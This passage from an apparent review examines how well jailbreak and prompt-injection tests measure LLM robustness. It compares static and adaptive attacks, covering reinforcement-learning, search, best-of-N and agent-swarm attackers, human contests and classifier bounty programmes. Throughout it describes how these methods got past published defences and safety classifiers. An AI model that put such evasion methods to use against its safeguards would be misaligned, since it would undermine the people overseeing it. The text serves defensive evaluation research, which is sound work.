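Other finders have nowhere to report a jailbreak and consider it too dangerous to post. Barton-Cooper claims to have emailed xAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and to have received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper has not released the prompt, so outsiders can't check its strength, and no public collection contains it.

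Attackers may also sell jailbreaks or keep them for their own use. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) describes Telegram offers of jailbreaks for Claude models, including Opus 4.8, and a forum user who claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, a day after the model's release. ZeroFox sells intelligence about such threats, and the sellers have an incentive to exaggerate. The posts are good evidence that people advertise jailbreaks privately, but not that the jailbreaks work.

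If a finder reports an attack privately and the developer fixes it, leaving the attack out of a collection does little harm to a test of that developer's model. The omission matters more for tests of other companies' models because, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the agreements don't clearly allow a finder to warn a second developer. It is worse still when a criminal keeps an attack secret, because neither the developer nor the tester has seen it. Public collections are probably weakest on the most dangerous subjects, where confidentiality rules are strict and responsible finders are least willing to publish.

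### Replacing the test set

If test prompts go stale, one answer is to keep making new ones. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, automated this with a system called JBDistill:

1. Take the 200 plain requests in HarmBench.
2. Use existing attack programs on four small open models to turn the requests into a large pool of jailbreaks.
3. Count how many of the four models each jailbreak breaks.
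4. Select a fixed set based on those counts, and use it to test other models.

A tester makes a new edition by adding newer models or attack programs and running the process again. Every model in an edition gets the same prompts, so the scores are easier to compare than those from separate red-teaming exercises.

Zhang and colleagues tested several ways of choosing the prompts and compared the results with existing public sets. The second column below gives average success on models not used to build JBDistill. The third gives the share of model pairs whose scores differed clearly, with 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap.

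| Test set | Average attack success rate | Pairs of models separated |
|---|---|---|
| Plain HarmBench requests | 18.4% | 75.6% |
| HarmBench requests with public DAN jailbreaks | 27.4% | 75.6% |
| WildJailbreaks | 63.2% | 86.7% |
| JBDistill, random choice from the pool | 53.1% | 86.7% |
| JBDistill, jailbreaks that broke the most models | 81.8% | 71.1% |
| JBDistill, best jailbreaks for each request | 73.3% | 84.4% |

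Choosing jailbreak prompts by their success on four small models raised their success rate on other models from 53.1% to 81.8%, so weaknesses carried over well. But the most successful set was the worst at telling models apart, and it covered only 77.5% of the original requests. Choosing the best jailbreaks for each request gave a somewhat lower success rate, but it covered every request and ranked the models more clearly.

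The comparison also shows that a public set can still be useful. WildJailbreaks, a 2024 set from Jiang and colleagues, scored more than twice as high as the older DAN prompts. Its age, its variety and how much developers had trained against it could all have contributed to the difference.

JBDistill can produce new prompts by running the same attack programs again, but these may differ from the old ones more in wording than in technique. A developer could run the same programs and train on the results. Keeping each edition secret until after the test would prevent training on its exact prompts, but not on similar ones. Each new edition is also still a static test, with a fixed set of prompts.

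## How far measured robustness falls when the attacker adapts

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences again, using methods fitted to each one, to measure how much static tests can miss. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The results were released in October 2025, and the paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

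### Twelve defences, four kinds of attack

Three of the defences add text to the prompt. Spotlighting marks which parts of the prompt are trusted, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside text, and RPO adds an automatically optimised instruction meant to prevent harmful answers. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate detectors that block suspicious text. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a hidden check. MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and flags an attack if the model takes the same actions.

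The study tested only two of its twelve defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks. It tested the other ten against prompt injection, so most of its results are indirect evidence about safeguards meant to stop a model from giving harmful help.

Every attack followed the same cycle of proposing an input, scoring the result, keeping the best candidates and revising them. The team used four methods:

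- A gradient attack calculates from the model's internal workings which changes to the text would help most. The team used it only on RPO.
- A reinforcement-learning attack trains an attacking model by rewarding it for success. It had 32 sessions of five attempts on each test case.
- A search attack has a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
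- In a public contest, over 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

The team chose the attack methods that looked most promising for each defence and checked the successful attacks by hand. They didn't try to limit the resources they used, because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence at all. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours doesn't offer real computational security.

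Against the two jailbreak defences, the reinforcement-learning attack got harmful answers to 98% of requests with RPO in place and 100% with Circuit Breakers.

### A fixed attack and a search on the same benchmark

The most detailed comparison uses AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark in which an AI agent handles tasks such as email, team chat and travel bookings. The static test used a single attack template that comes with the benchmark. The search attack targeted 80 of the benchmark's scenarios. Each cell below gives the share of scenarios in which the template succeeded, followed by the share in which the search did.

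| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 100% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 28% → 99% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 25% → 100% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 31% → 94% | 6% → 94% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 1% → 61% | 0% → 64% |
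| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 99% | 4% → 95% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 33% → 82% | 4% → 82% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 23% → 95% | 0% → 84% |

Averaged over the 28 combinations with an added defence, the template succeeded in 11% of scenarios and the search in 83%.

Some of the low static figures have little to do with the defence. Nasr's team describes static success rates as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, but the 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama already trained to resist injections. MetaSecAlign's developers reported a static rate of 2% for it, against the 5% in the table. On Gemini, Spotlighting barely changed the static rate. The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so any of these defences tested on that model with that template would get a perfect score, which wouldn't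 show whether the defence worked. *AutoDojo* (2026), a later benchmark that generates new injections, has the same problem with its static attack on Claude Haiku 4.5, which succeeded only 0.3% of the time without any defence.

The defences differ a little in how well they resist the search. Spotlighting and PIGuard cut its success on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to about half, although each figure comes from one run per scenario and results varied a good deal between runs. PIGuard was the most resistant defence on three of the four models, but it also blocked a lot of legitimate work, cutting the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

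The template had one attempt and the search had up to 800, so persistence could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. When the search succeeded, it needed a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the combination. *GPT-Red*, an OpenAI study (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), also compared an attacker that learned from each failure with one that made the same number of independent attempts. The attacker that learned succeeded more often, and its lead was larger at higher budgets.

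Knowing how a defence works also helps the attacker. Against MELON on Llama, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% of the time when the team gave it the details.

Nasr and colleagues looked over the search's attacks and noticed no strategy that was completely new to the literature or the internet. If this informal check is right, the search succeeded by fitting familiar techniques to each scenario. So even if human-written jailbreaks mostly use a few techniques, collecting examples of each one wouldn't make a static test reliable.

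### People and programs

The contest used AgentDojo too. Contestants wrote an injection, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and tried again. Nobody told them which defence they faced, or whether there was one.

On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, people collectively broke 100% and automated search broke 69%. But up to several hundred people attacked each scenario, while the search had only one run at each, so the gap doesn't show that people are much better attackers. If 300 people each had an independent 2% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one of them would succeed 99.8% of the time, although nearly all of them would fail.

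Individuals did about as well as the search program. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. The comparison is rough because people put more effort into some scenarios than others. Nasr and colleagues also think it plausible that the program would do considerably better with several independent runs.

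The average submission is a much weaker test of a defence than the crowd as a whole. For each of five defences, the organisers ran the same task on six models with and without the defence. In 17 of the 30 comparisons, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the defence in place. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the success rate was 9.3% without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. The detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The contest paid $200 for the shortest working attack on each challenge, so people who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, and each one that worked counted as another success.

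A low average success rate can make a model look more robust than it is. On one travel task, the success rate per submission against GPT-5 rounds to 0.0%, yet the organisers say that contestants beat every challenge in the study. The fixed template and the average submission were weak measures of robustness in this study. Human testing was a strong measure, at least when it counted the best result anyone in a large group achieved.

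### Skilled people in longer conversations

The contest covered only prompt injection, so evidence on jailbreaks by human attackers has to come from other studies. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced red-teamers for the data company Scale AI to attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B through a chat window. The models are old now, but few studies since have tested the same jailbreak defences against both human and automated attacks.

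The red-teamers worked through 240 harmful requests. Each person had at most 30 minutes per request, and a second or third person sometimes started again from scratch. A success had to convince both a human reviewer and GPT-4o. For comparison, the team ran six automated attacks, each limited to a single message:

| Defence | Human red-teamers | Best single automated attack | Any of the automated attacks |
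|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

Li and colleagues summarise this as people succeeding more than 70% of the time against defences that automated attacks broke at single-digit rates. That summary fits Cygnet, whose automated figures come from its developers' own tests, and roughly fits LAT. It doesn't fit the other two defences, because people broke RR on only about half of the requests and the automated attacks together broke DERTA on more than two thirds.

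The ranking also changed. Cygnet looked safer than RR in automated tests but did worse against people.

This study doesn't compare fixed attacks with adaptive ones. At least one of the automated methods, PAIR, is adaptive, and it still did poorly on three of the defences. The human attackers had better methods and could also send several messages, which they did in 92% of their successful attacks, so the study can't separate the effect of skill from the effect of extra messages. Li and colleagues warn against treating the result as proof that people are better attackers than programs, partly because human red-teaming costs orders of magnitude more.

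Their time limit was also fairly short. Successful attacks took an average of 13 to 17 minutes, depending on the defence, and a real attacker who wants help with one harmful project could spend far longer. On a different task, recovering biology knowledge that developers had tried to remove from a model, 30 minutes was too short for the red-teamers, who had no technical background in the subject. Given 240 hours in total, they beat the combined automated attacks by 25.6 percentage points.

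### The same defended models under both tests

A better way to isolate the effect of adaptation is to test each defended model with both fixed attacks and an attacker trained against it. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell did this for two defences on five small open models in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026).

Both defences teach a model to treat a disguised request like the plain request behind it. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to give the disguised request the answer it would have given to the plain one. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead trains the model's internal activity just before it starts to answer to look the same whether or not the request is disguised. For the jailbreak tests, each model trained on about 100 pairs of plain and disguised requests.

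The static test used jailbreaks that the models had not seen in training. For the adaptive test, Shah's team trained a separate attacker against each target, using a small language model and roughly 1,800 attempts. The attacker then had 40 attempts at each request, and the request counted as broken if any of them succeeded. The figures are attack success rates per request, first with the fixed jailbreaks and then with the trained attacker.

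| Model | No added defence | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% → 94% | 4.5% → 1% | 0% → 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 18.4% → 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% → 100% | 2.4% → 14% | 51.0% → 36% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% → 88% | 11.2% → 33% | 14.3% → 57% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% → 97% | 1.0% → 0% | 0% → 15.3% |

On three of the five models, ACT kept the success rate near zero in both tests. These are the clearest cases so far in which a low static result was about right. The trained attacker succeeded on at least 88% of requests on every model when no defence was added, but it was much weaker than a well-resourced attacker and had no access to the models' internals. ACT also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by about 3 to 8 points.

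The static test overstated robustness in other cases. No fixed jailbreak worked on Phi-4-reasoning with BCT, but the trained attacker succeeded on 15% of requests. On Gemma with BCT, the trained attacker's success rate was four times that of the fixed jailbreaks.

On Qwen3-1.7B with BCT, the trained attacker did worse than the fixed jailbreaks. A real attacker could use either, so the model's worst-case failure rate is at least 51%. *AutoDojo*'s adaptive attack also did worse than its static attack in a few cases, because the benchmark requires every new injection to differ from the known ones. An adaptive test should therefore supplement a static one, much as the minimum-guess-number heuristic combines several password crackers.

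Shah and colleagues then trained the same models to resist prompt injection. The attacks were meant to make the model begin its answer with a particular word. Here the first figure is the average success rate of several fixed attacks, and the second is the share of cases in which at least one of the trained attacker's eight attempts worked.

| Model | No added defence | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
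| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.3% → 100% | 39.3% → 37.0% | 27.6% → 57.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.8% → 96.3% | 0.7% → 59.3% | 2.5% → 94.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7% → 100% | 0.2% → 63.0% | 1.0% → 80.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 76.9% → 100% | 2.0% → 96.3% | 3.1% → 98.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.6% → 90.9% | 34.2% → 49.5% | 17.8% → 42.6% |

(Another table in the paper gives slightly different values for three of the adaptive figures, with a difference of at most four points.)

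The extra attempts explain only a little of the increase. On Qwen3-8B with ACT, eight independent attempts at the fixed attacks' average rate of 0.7% would produce a success at most 5.5% of the time, but the trained attacker reached 59%. The static test also misranked BCT and ACT on GPT-OSS-20B, where BCT did better than ACT against fixed attacks but worse against the trained attacker.

On Qwen3-8B, the same training method withstood every adaptive jailbreak but failed against most adaptive prompt injections. The attackers and tasks differed between the two tests, so this doesn't prove that jailbreaks are easier to stop. But Nasr's team measured the gap almost entirely on prompt injection, and this result is a good reason not to apply that gap directly to safeguards against harmful help.

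### Newer models and stronger attackers

The gap between static and adaptive results isn't always as wide as in the 2025 study. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested a range of defences on two small models and recorded the highest success rate of any attack in each category. On Qwen3-4B, that rate, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B it rose by 11.5 percentage points. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign were again among the best defences in the static test, and adaptive attacks on this group succeeded up to 50% of the time. That is well below the 96% that Nasr's team reached against MetaSecAlign, though the models and attackers differed.

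Automated attackers have also improved. Wallace and colleagues trained one called GPT-Red, using about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent flagship models. They tested it against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from a public prompt injection contest held in late 2025, and it did far better than the contestants. GPT-5.5, which was not specially trained to attack, roughly matched the contestants' average success rate with a single attempt and no practice on the target. Wallace and colleagues note that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never produce.

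OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. None of the contestants' old attacks worked when the team replayed them on the new model, and fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's new attempts succeeded. The model did worse against strong attacks and types of scenario that the team had kept out of its training, resisting between just over half and 89% of attacks. The under-4% figure may understate GPT-5.6's vulnerability, because the model had trained against the same attacker. However, the test left out the protections that OpenAI adds around the model.

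Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind directly measured the effect of the attacker's strength in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They had 16 copies of a model work together on each attack and share notes. Their 100 scenarios asked the target to take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, so the target couldn't resist the attack just by recognising danger. The table shows how often attacks succeeded as the attacking model became more capable, with a limit of 150 queries (320 in the last column).

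| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks | Gemini 4 Argon attacks | Gemini 4 Argon, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 93% | 95% | 99% |

A tester who had only the Flash models would have found no weakness in Gemini 4 Argon, even with an adaptive attack and 150 queries per scenario. The results of adaptive tests therefore also depend on the evaluator, a problem password researchers also faced. Testing with the recorded contest attacks would have been just as reassuring, since they succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

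These results are for the models without Google's classifiers and other outside protections, and harmless requests are probably easier to get past a model than dangerous ones. Kurakin and colleagues also ran a variant of their attack on Gemini 3.6 Flash with its outside protections switched on, and it succeeded in only six of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries. In 2025, the search by Nasr's team needed a median of 13 queries to break Gemini 2.5 Pro and eventually succeeded in every scenario. The attackers were different, but a difference this large suggests that the defences have improved substantially.

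The UK AI Security Institute has evidence that even extensive human testing of safeguards against jailbreaks can miss a serious weakness. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues reported that an automated attack evaded the strongest safeguards in commercial use. Those safeguards rely on a type of classifier system that had withstood thousands of hours of human red-teaming.

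### Defences that don't rely on the model's judgement

Nasr and colleagues left out one promising kind of defence, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any outside text, so an injected instruction can't change the plan. Attacks on such systems would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, and a fair test would need scenarios in which the agent's next step depends on what it reads. These systems also suit a narrower range of tasks.

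*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews defences that use fixed rules outside the model to decide which actions an agent may take. Their developers have tried some adaptive attacks on them, but most of the published security figures come from static benchmarks, and nobody has tested these defences independently and systematically, as Nasr's team did with 12 others. A fixed rule is harder to bypass than a classifier because rewording the text isn't enough, so the failure of those 12 is weak evidence that these would fail.

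*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models under nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but an ordinary program that checked each answer before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This check was possible because the form of the secret was known in advance. Instructions for making a weapon have no fixed form, so a safeguard against harmful help usually has to rely on another model to judge the answer, and an attacker can try to fool that model.

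## What can be inferred from a human red-teaming result

Suppose that red-teamers make 3,000 attempts to jailbreak a model and all of them fail. The true success rate may still be above zero, because the testers may have been unlucky. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

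*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

For 3,000 attempts the bound is about 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts.

A rate that low may not protect against a persistent attacker. At 0.1% per attempt, someone who makes 10,000 attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once. At 0.01% the chance is still 63%, yet a test of 3,000 attempts would find nothing 74% of the time. To be 95% confident that an attacker making 10,000 attempts has less than a 5% chance of succeeding, testers would need about 584,000 failures in a row, 58 times the attacker's number of attempts.

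### What counts as one attempt

These figures are valid only if attempts are independent and equally good, but a red-teamer usually spends hours on variations of one idea. In the extreme case, ten people each make 300 attempts at a single idea, and each idea either works or doesn't. The test then covers only ten ideas, and the upper bound on the share of ideas that work is 26%. For most real tests, the bound is between 26% and 0.1%, but it can't be determined from the number of attempts alone.

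People also differ in skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only one person in a thousand can break a system within a week. A test with 200 randomly chosen people would have an 82% chance of including none of them. Recruiting experienced people improves the odds, but only if the recruiters can recognise the relevant skill.

Finding a universal jailbreak can take days, so counting people or hours makes more sense than counting attempts. The same formula works for people. If the rate of discovery is constant, a test of *h* hours without a success gives an upper bound of about three successes per *h* hours.

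### New techniques from the same testers

When testers do succeed, their successes give some information about what they have missed. The Good–Turing estimate of the unseen mass, which the earlier discussion applied to passwords, works for techniques too:

chance that the next success uses a new technique ≈ (techniques seen exactly once) / (number of successes).

If 20 of 1,000 successful attacks each use a technique that no other attack in the sample uses, the next successful attack has about a 2% chance of using a new technique. The same estimate inspired Blocki and Liu's split-sample bound on password guessing.

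Like any count of techniques, the estimate depends on how finely someone divides them, so the same attacks could give an estimate of 50% or close to zero. It also covers only successful attacks, so it doesn't show how often attempts succeed.

A low estimate doesn't apply to a different pool of testers. If the 1,000 successes came from hobbyists typing into a chat window, a team with a cluster of graphics processors might use an automated search that none of them could have run. All of the team's successes could then be new, and the 2% estimate would still be right for the hobbyists. Similarly, most tactics in the second chatbot log that Jiang's team studied were new.

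Software engineers have used this kind of estimate for fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find flaws. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the estimate to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's wartime work on the German navy's Enigma cipher. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) drew on ecology, where researchers use the estimate to judge how many species a survey has missed. Each input is like an animal caught in the survey, and its species is how the program behaves on that input, such as the path it takes through the code.

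Even when a fuzzer has found no flaw, Böhme's approach can estimate an upper limit on the chance that the next input will expose one. Suppose the fuzzer has run a million inputs and 50 of them each took a path that no other input took. The next input then has about a 0.005% chance of showing new behaviour. If exposing a flaw counts as a behaviour of its own, the first input to expose one must show new behaviour, so the chance that the next input exposes a flaw can't be higher than that.

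Many fuzzers learn during a run by keeping the inputs that reached new code and varying them further. Böhme tested the estimates on one such fuzzer, running it on six programs for a total of 8.2 months, and found that they were reasonably accurate and improved over time. But Böhme and Liyanage (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, showed that this learning raises the probability of finding a given error as the run continues. An engineer who stops when the estimated risk falls below an acceptable level is therefore badly misled, and might have to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk is that low. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, describe the same problem as an obstacle to predicting how quickly a fuzzer will reach new code.

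Böhme and Liyanage developed new estimators to deal with this, but they would be difficult to apply to people. A fuzzer learns by a written rule that a statistician can analyse, whereas a red-teamer learns from partial answers, colleagues and new material online. The error is probably in the same direction for people, though. If testers are getting better at attacking a system, the results from their first week make it look safer than it will be in their second.

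### A clean test and a broken system

Anthropic's tests of its constitutional classifiers illustrate most of these problems. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on examples that a model had generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. One classifier checks what the user writes and another checks the model's answer as it appears. Anthropic first ran a bug bounty programme, which paid outsiders for successful attacks, and then opened a demo to the public in February 2025. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the results of both.

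| | Bounty programme | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 |
| Duration | Two months | Seven days |
| Task | Ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
| Highest prize | $15,000 | $20,000, announced on the third day |
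| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic usually describes the bounty programme as "over 3,000 hours", which is the low end of the range. The public demo had more participants but probably not more hours of work.

The two results are more compatible than they look. None of the 183 bounty participants succeeded, which puts the 95% upper bound on the success rate among similar people at 1.6%. In the demo, one team among 339 participants found a universal jailbreak, a rate of roughly 0.3%. If the bounty participants had had the same chance, there would still have been a 58% probability that all 183 failed. Counting hours instead of people, at one discovery per 3,700 hours, a test of 4,720 hours would find nothing 28% of the time. The bounty result was therefore not strong evidence that a test like the demo would also find no universal jailbreak.

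The bounty programme and the demo also tested different systems. The bounty programme used a prototype that refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, far too much for a real product. Sharma's team then built a more practical version and tested it with automated attacks. Only 4.4% of these succeeded, compared with 86% on the same model without classifiers. No single way of transforming the prompts worked on all ten test questions, which the team took as a sign that the new classifiers would stop universal jailbreaks too. But participants in the demo found a universal jailbreak for a system of this kind in less than a week.

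Nobody completed the demo's eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so on the sixth and seventh. If success had been equally likely on every day, the chance of all four succeeding in the last two days would have been under 1%. Learning is one explanation, but the prizes also appeared only on the third day, and working through eight questions takes time whatever the method. Whatever the reason, if the demo had ended two days earlier, Anthropic would have reported another test in which nobody succeeded.

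Of those four, Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline case, which needed changes for some questions and needed parts of the answer supplied for the last. The other two got detailed answers to all eight questions with methods that did not meet the contest's definition of universal, a difference that would matter little to an attacker who wanted those answers.

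Willison (2025) made a related objection to the bounty programme, that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have exposed worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues received several such jailbreaks. Of the 113 reports submitted, nine contained answers to more than six of the ten questions in at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. No report contained fully detailed answers to more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports.

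Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a weapons project has many steps, and a beginner needs reliable help with nearly all of them. If an attacker has a 60% chance of a good answer at each of ten steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. They offer this kind of model only as an illustration. It fits a complete beginner best, because someone with training may need help with just two or three steps and would be far more likely to get it.

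The test conditions helped the participants in some ways and held them back in others. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying the instructions out. Anthropic also left the demo's classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could have investigated suspicious users and repaired weaknesses. But real attackers have no seven-day deadline. Bounty participants could also collect their money once they reached half the detail, so they had little reason to look for anything stronger.

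One apparent universal jailbreak in the bounty programme did not count because an error in the surrounding software had let through up to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. Leaving it out is fair if the aim is to judge the classifiers, but an attacker targets the whole system and could have used the error.

### One success in 198,000 attempts

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports how later versions performed in further bounty programmes. The paper counts a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The last column below shows how many jailbreaks got answers to all eight.

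| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 1,000 attempts | Answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| Production version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 |

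The rate falls at every step, and Cunningham and colleagues may be right that the production version is the most robust, but the counts are too small to establish it. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. This calculation treats attempts as independent, so the real uncertainty is greater. The evidence for the two-stage system in the third row is somewhat better, because at the oldest system's rate testers would have found five or fewer only about 5% of the time.

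The two-stage system also provides unusually direct evidence that the result depends on the tester pool. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts without finding a jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions. Expert red-teamers working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. An upper bound calculated from the 569,000 attempts would have been precise, but it would not have applied to these experts.

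The production version withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming except for the one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find. Five people each working for a day could therefore easily have found nothing.

### Forecasting the effect of more attempts

Since no developer can match every attacker's budget, researchers have tried to extrapolate from small tests to large ones. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, did this for a simple automated attack. Their program repeatedly submitted a harmful request with random changes, such as odd capitalisation, stopping when the model complied or after 10,000 attempts. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now more than two years old, the attack succeeded on 41% of 159 requests within 100 attempts and on 78% within 10,000.

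If all the requests had been equally hard, a success rate of 41% after 100 attempts would have become 99.5% after 1,000. The actual rise was much slower, because the easy requests fell early and left the hard ones. Hughes and colleagues found that the attack success rate per request (ASR) followed a power law fairly closely:

−log(ASR) = *a* × *N*^(−*b*),

where *N* is the number of attempts and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the model. A curve through the two Sonnet figures has *b* ≈ 0.28, so every tenfold increase in attempts cuts −log(ASR) by nearly half. It passes through about 62% at 1,000 attempts and would reach about 88% at 100,000.

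Hughes's team tested the method by fitting curves to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the success rate for text prompts at 10,000. The predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. They were consistently too low for the most vulnerable models, and underestimating is the worse error in a safety forecast.

The forecast assumes that the attacker keeps using the same method on the same kind of request, and that nobody closes the account after the first few thousand suspicious messages. It also requires some successes in the test. If there are none, the measured attack success rate is zero, its logarithm is undefined, and there is no curve to fit.

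Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way around that last problem. A model's answers vary, so a prompt that has failed once may still have a small chance of working. They measured that chance for each prompt and studied how the highest values grow as the number of prompts increases. Call *Q*(*n*) the probability of success that only one prompt in *n* reaches. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for many distributions

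−log *Q*(*n*) = *c* × *n*^(−*k*)

once *n* is large enough, with *c* and *k* constant.

Suppose a developer measures 1,000 failed jailbreaks and finds that the best prompt in a hundred works once in a million tries and the best in a thousand works once in 10,000. In base-10 logarithms, −log *Q* has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. If it falls by another third with each further factor of ten, the developer can forecast that the best prompt in 10,000 will work 0.2% of the time and the best in 100,000 about 1.7% of the time, even though nobody has written those prompts yet.

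Jones and colleagues fitted the curve to the ten most effective prompts in each small test. When they used 900 prompts to forecast how effective the best of 90,000 would be, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third of all forecasts were too low. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate. In a smaller experiment, they looked for any answer containing a key piece of information. There, they correctly predicted whether some prompt would work more than half the time in three out of four cases.

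Failed prompts from a red-teaming exercise therefore contain information that a count of failures omits. A developer could run each one hundreds of times and see how close the best ones came to succeeding. A forecast based on those results would still apply only to more prompts from the same source. Jones and colleagues had a language model write all the prompts for each substance from one instruction, assumed that attackers don't adapt, and never extrapolated by more than a factor of about a thousand. They acknowledge that real adversaries may adjust their prompts to the model.

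### Forecasting from the attacker's ability

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) varied the attacker's ability instead of the number of attempts. They had language models attack other language models in more than 600 pairings, using four methods that imitate human red-teamers. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. They measured ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects.

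More capable models were better attackers, and more capable targets were harder to break. What mattered most was the gap between the two. To put scores and success rates on a scale without a floor or ceiling, Panfilov's team used the logit, logit(*x*) = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). Their middle estimate across targets is

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79.

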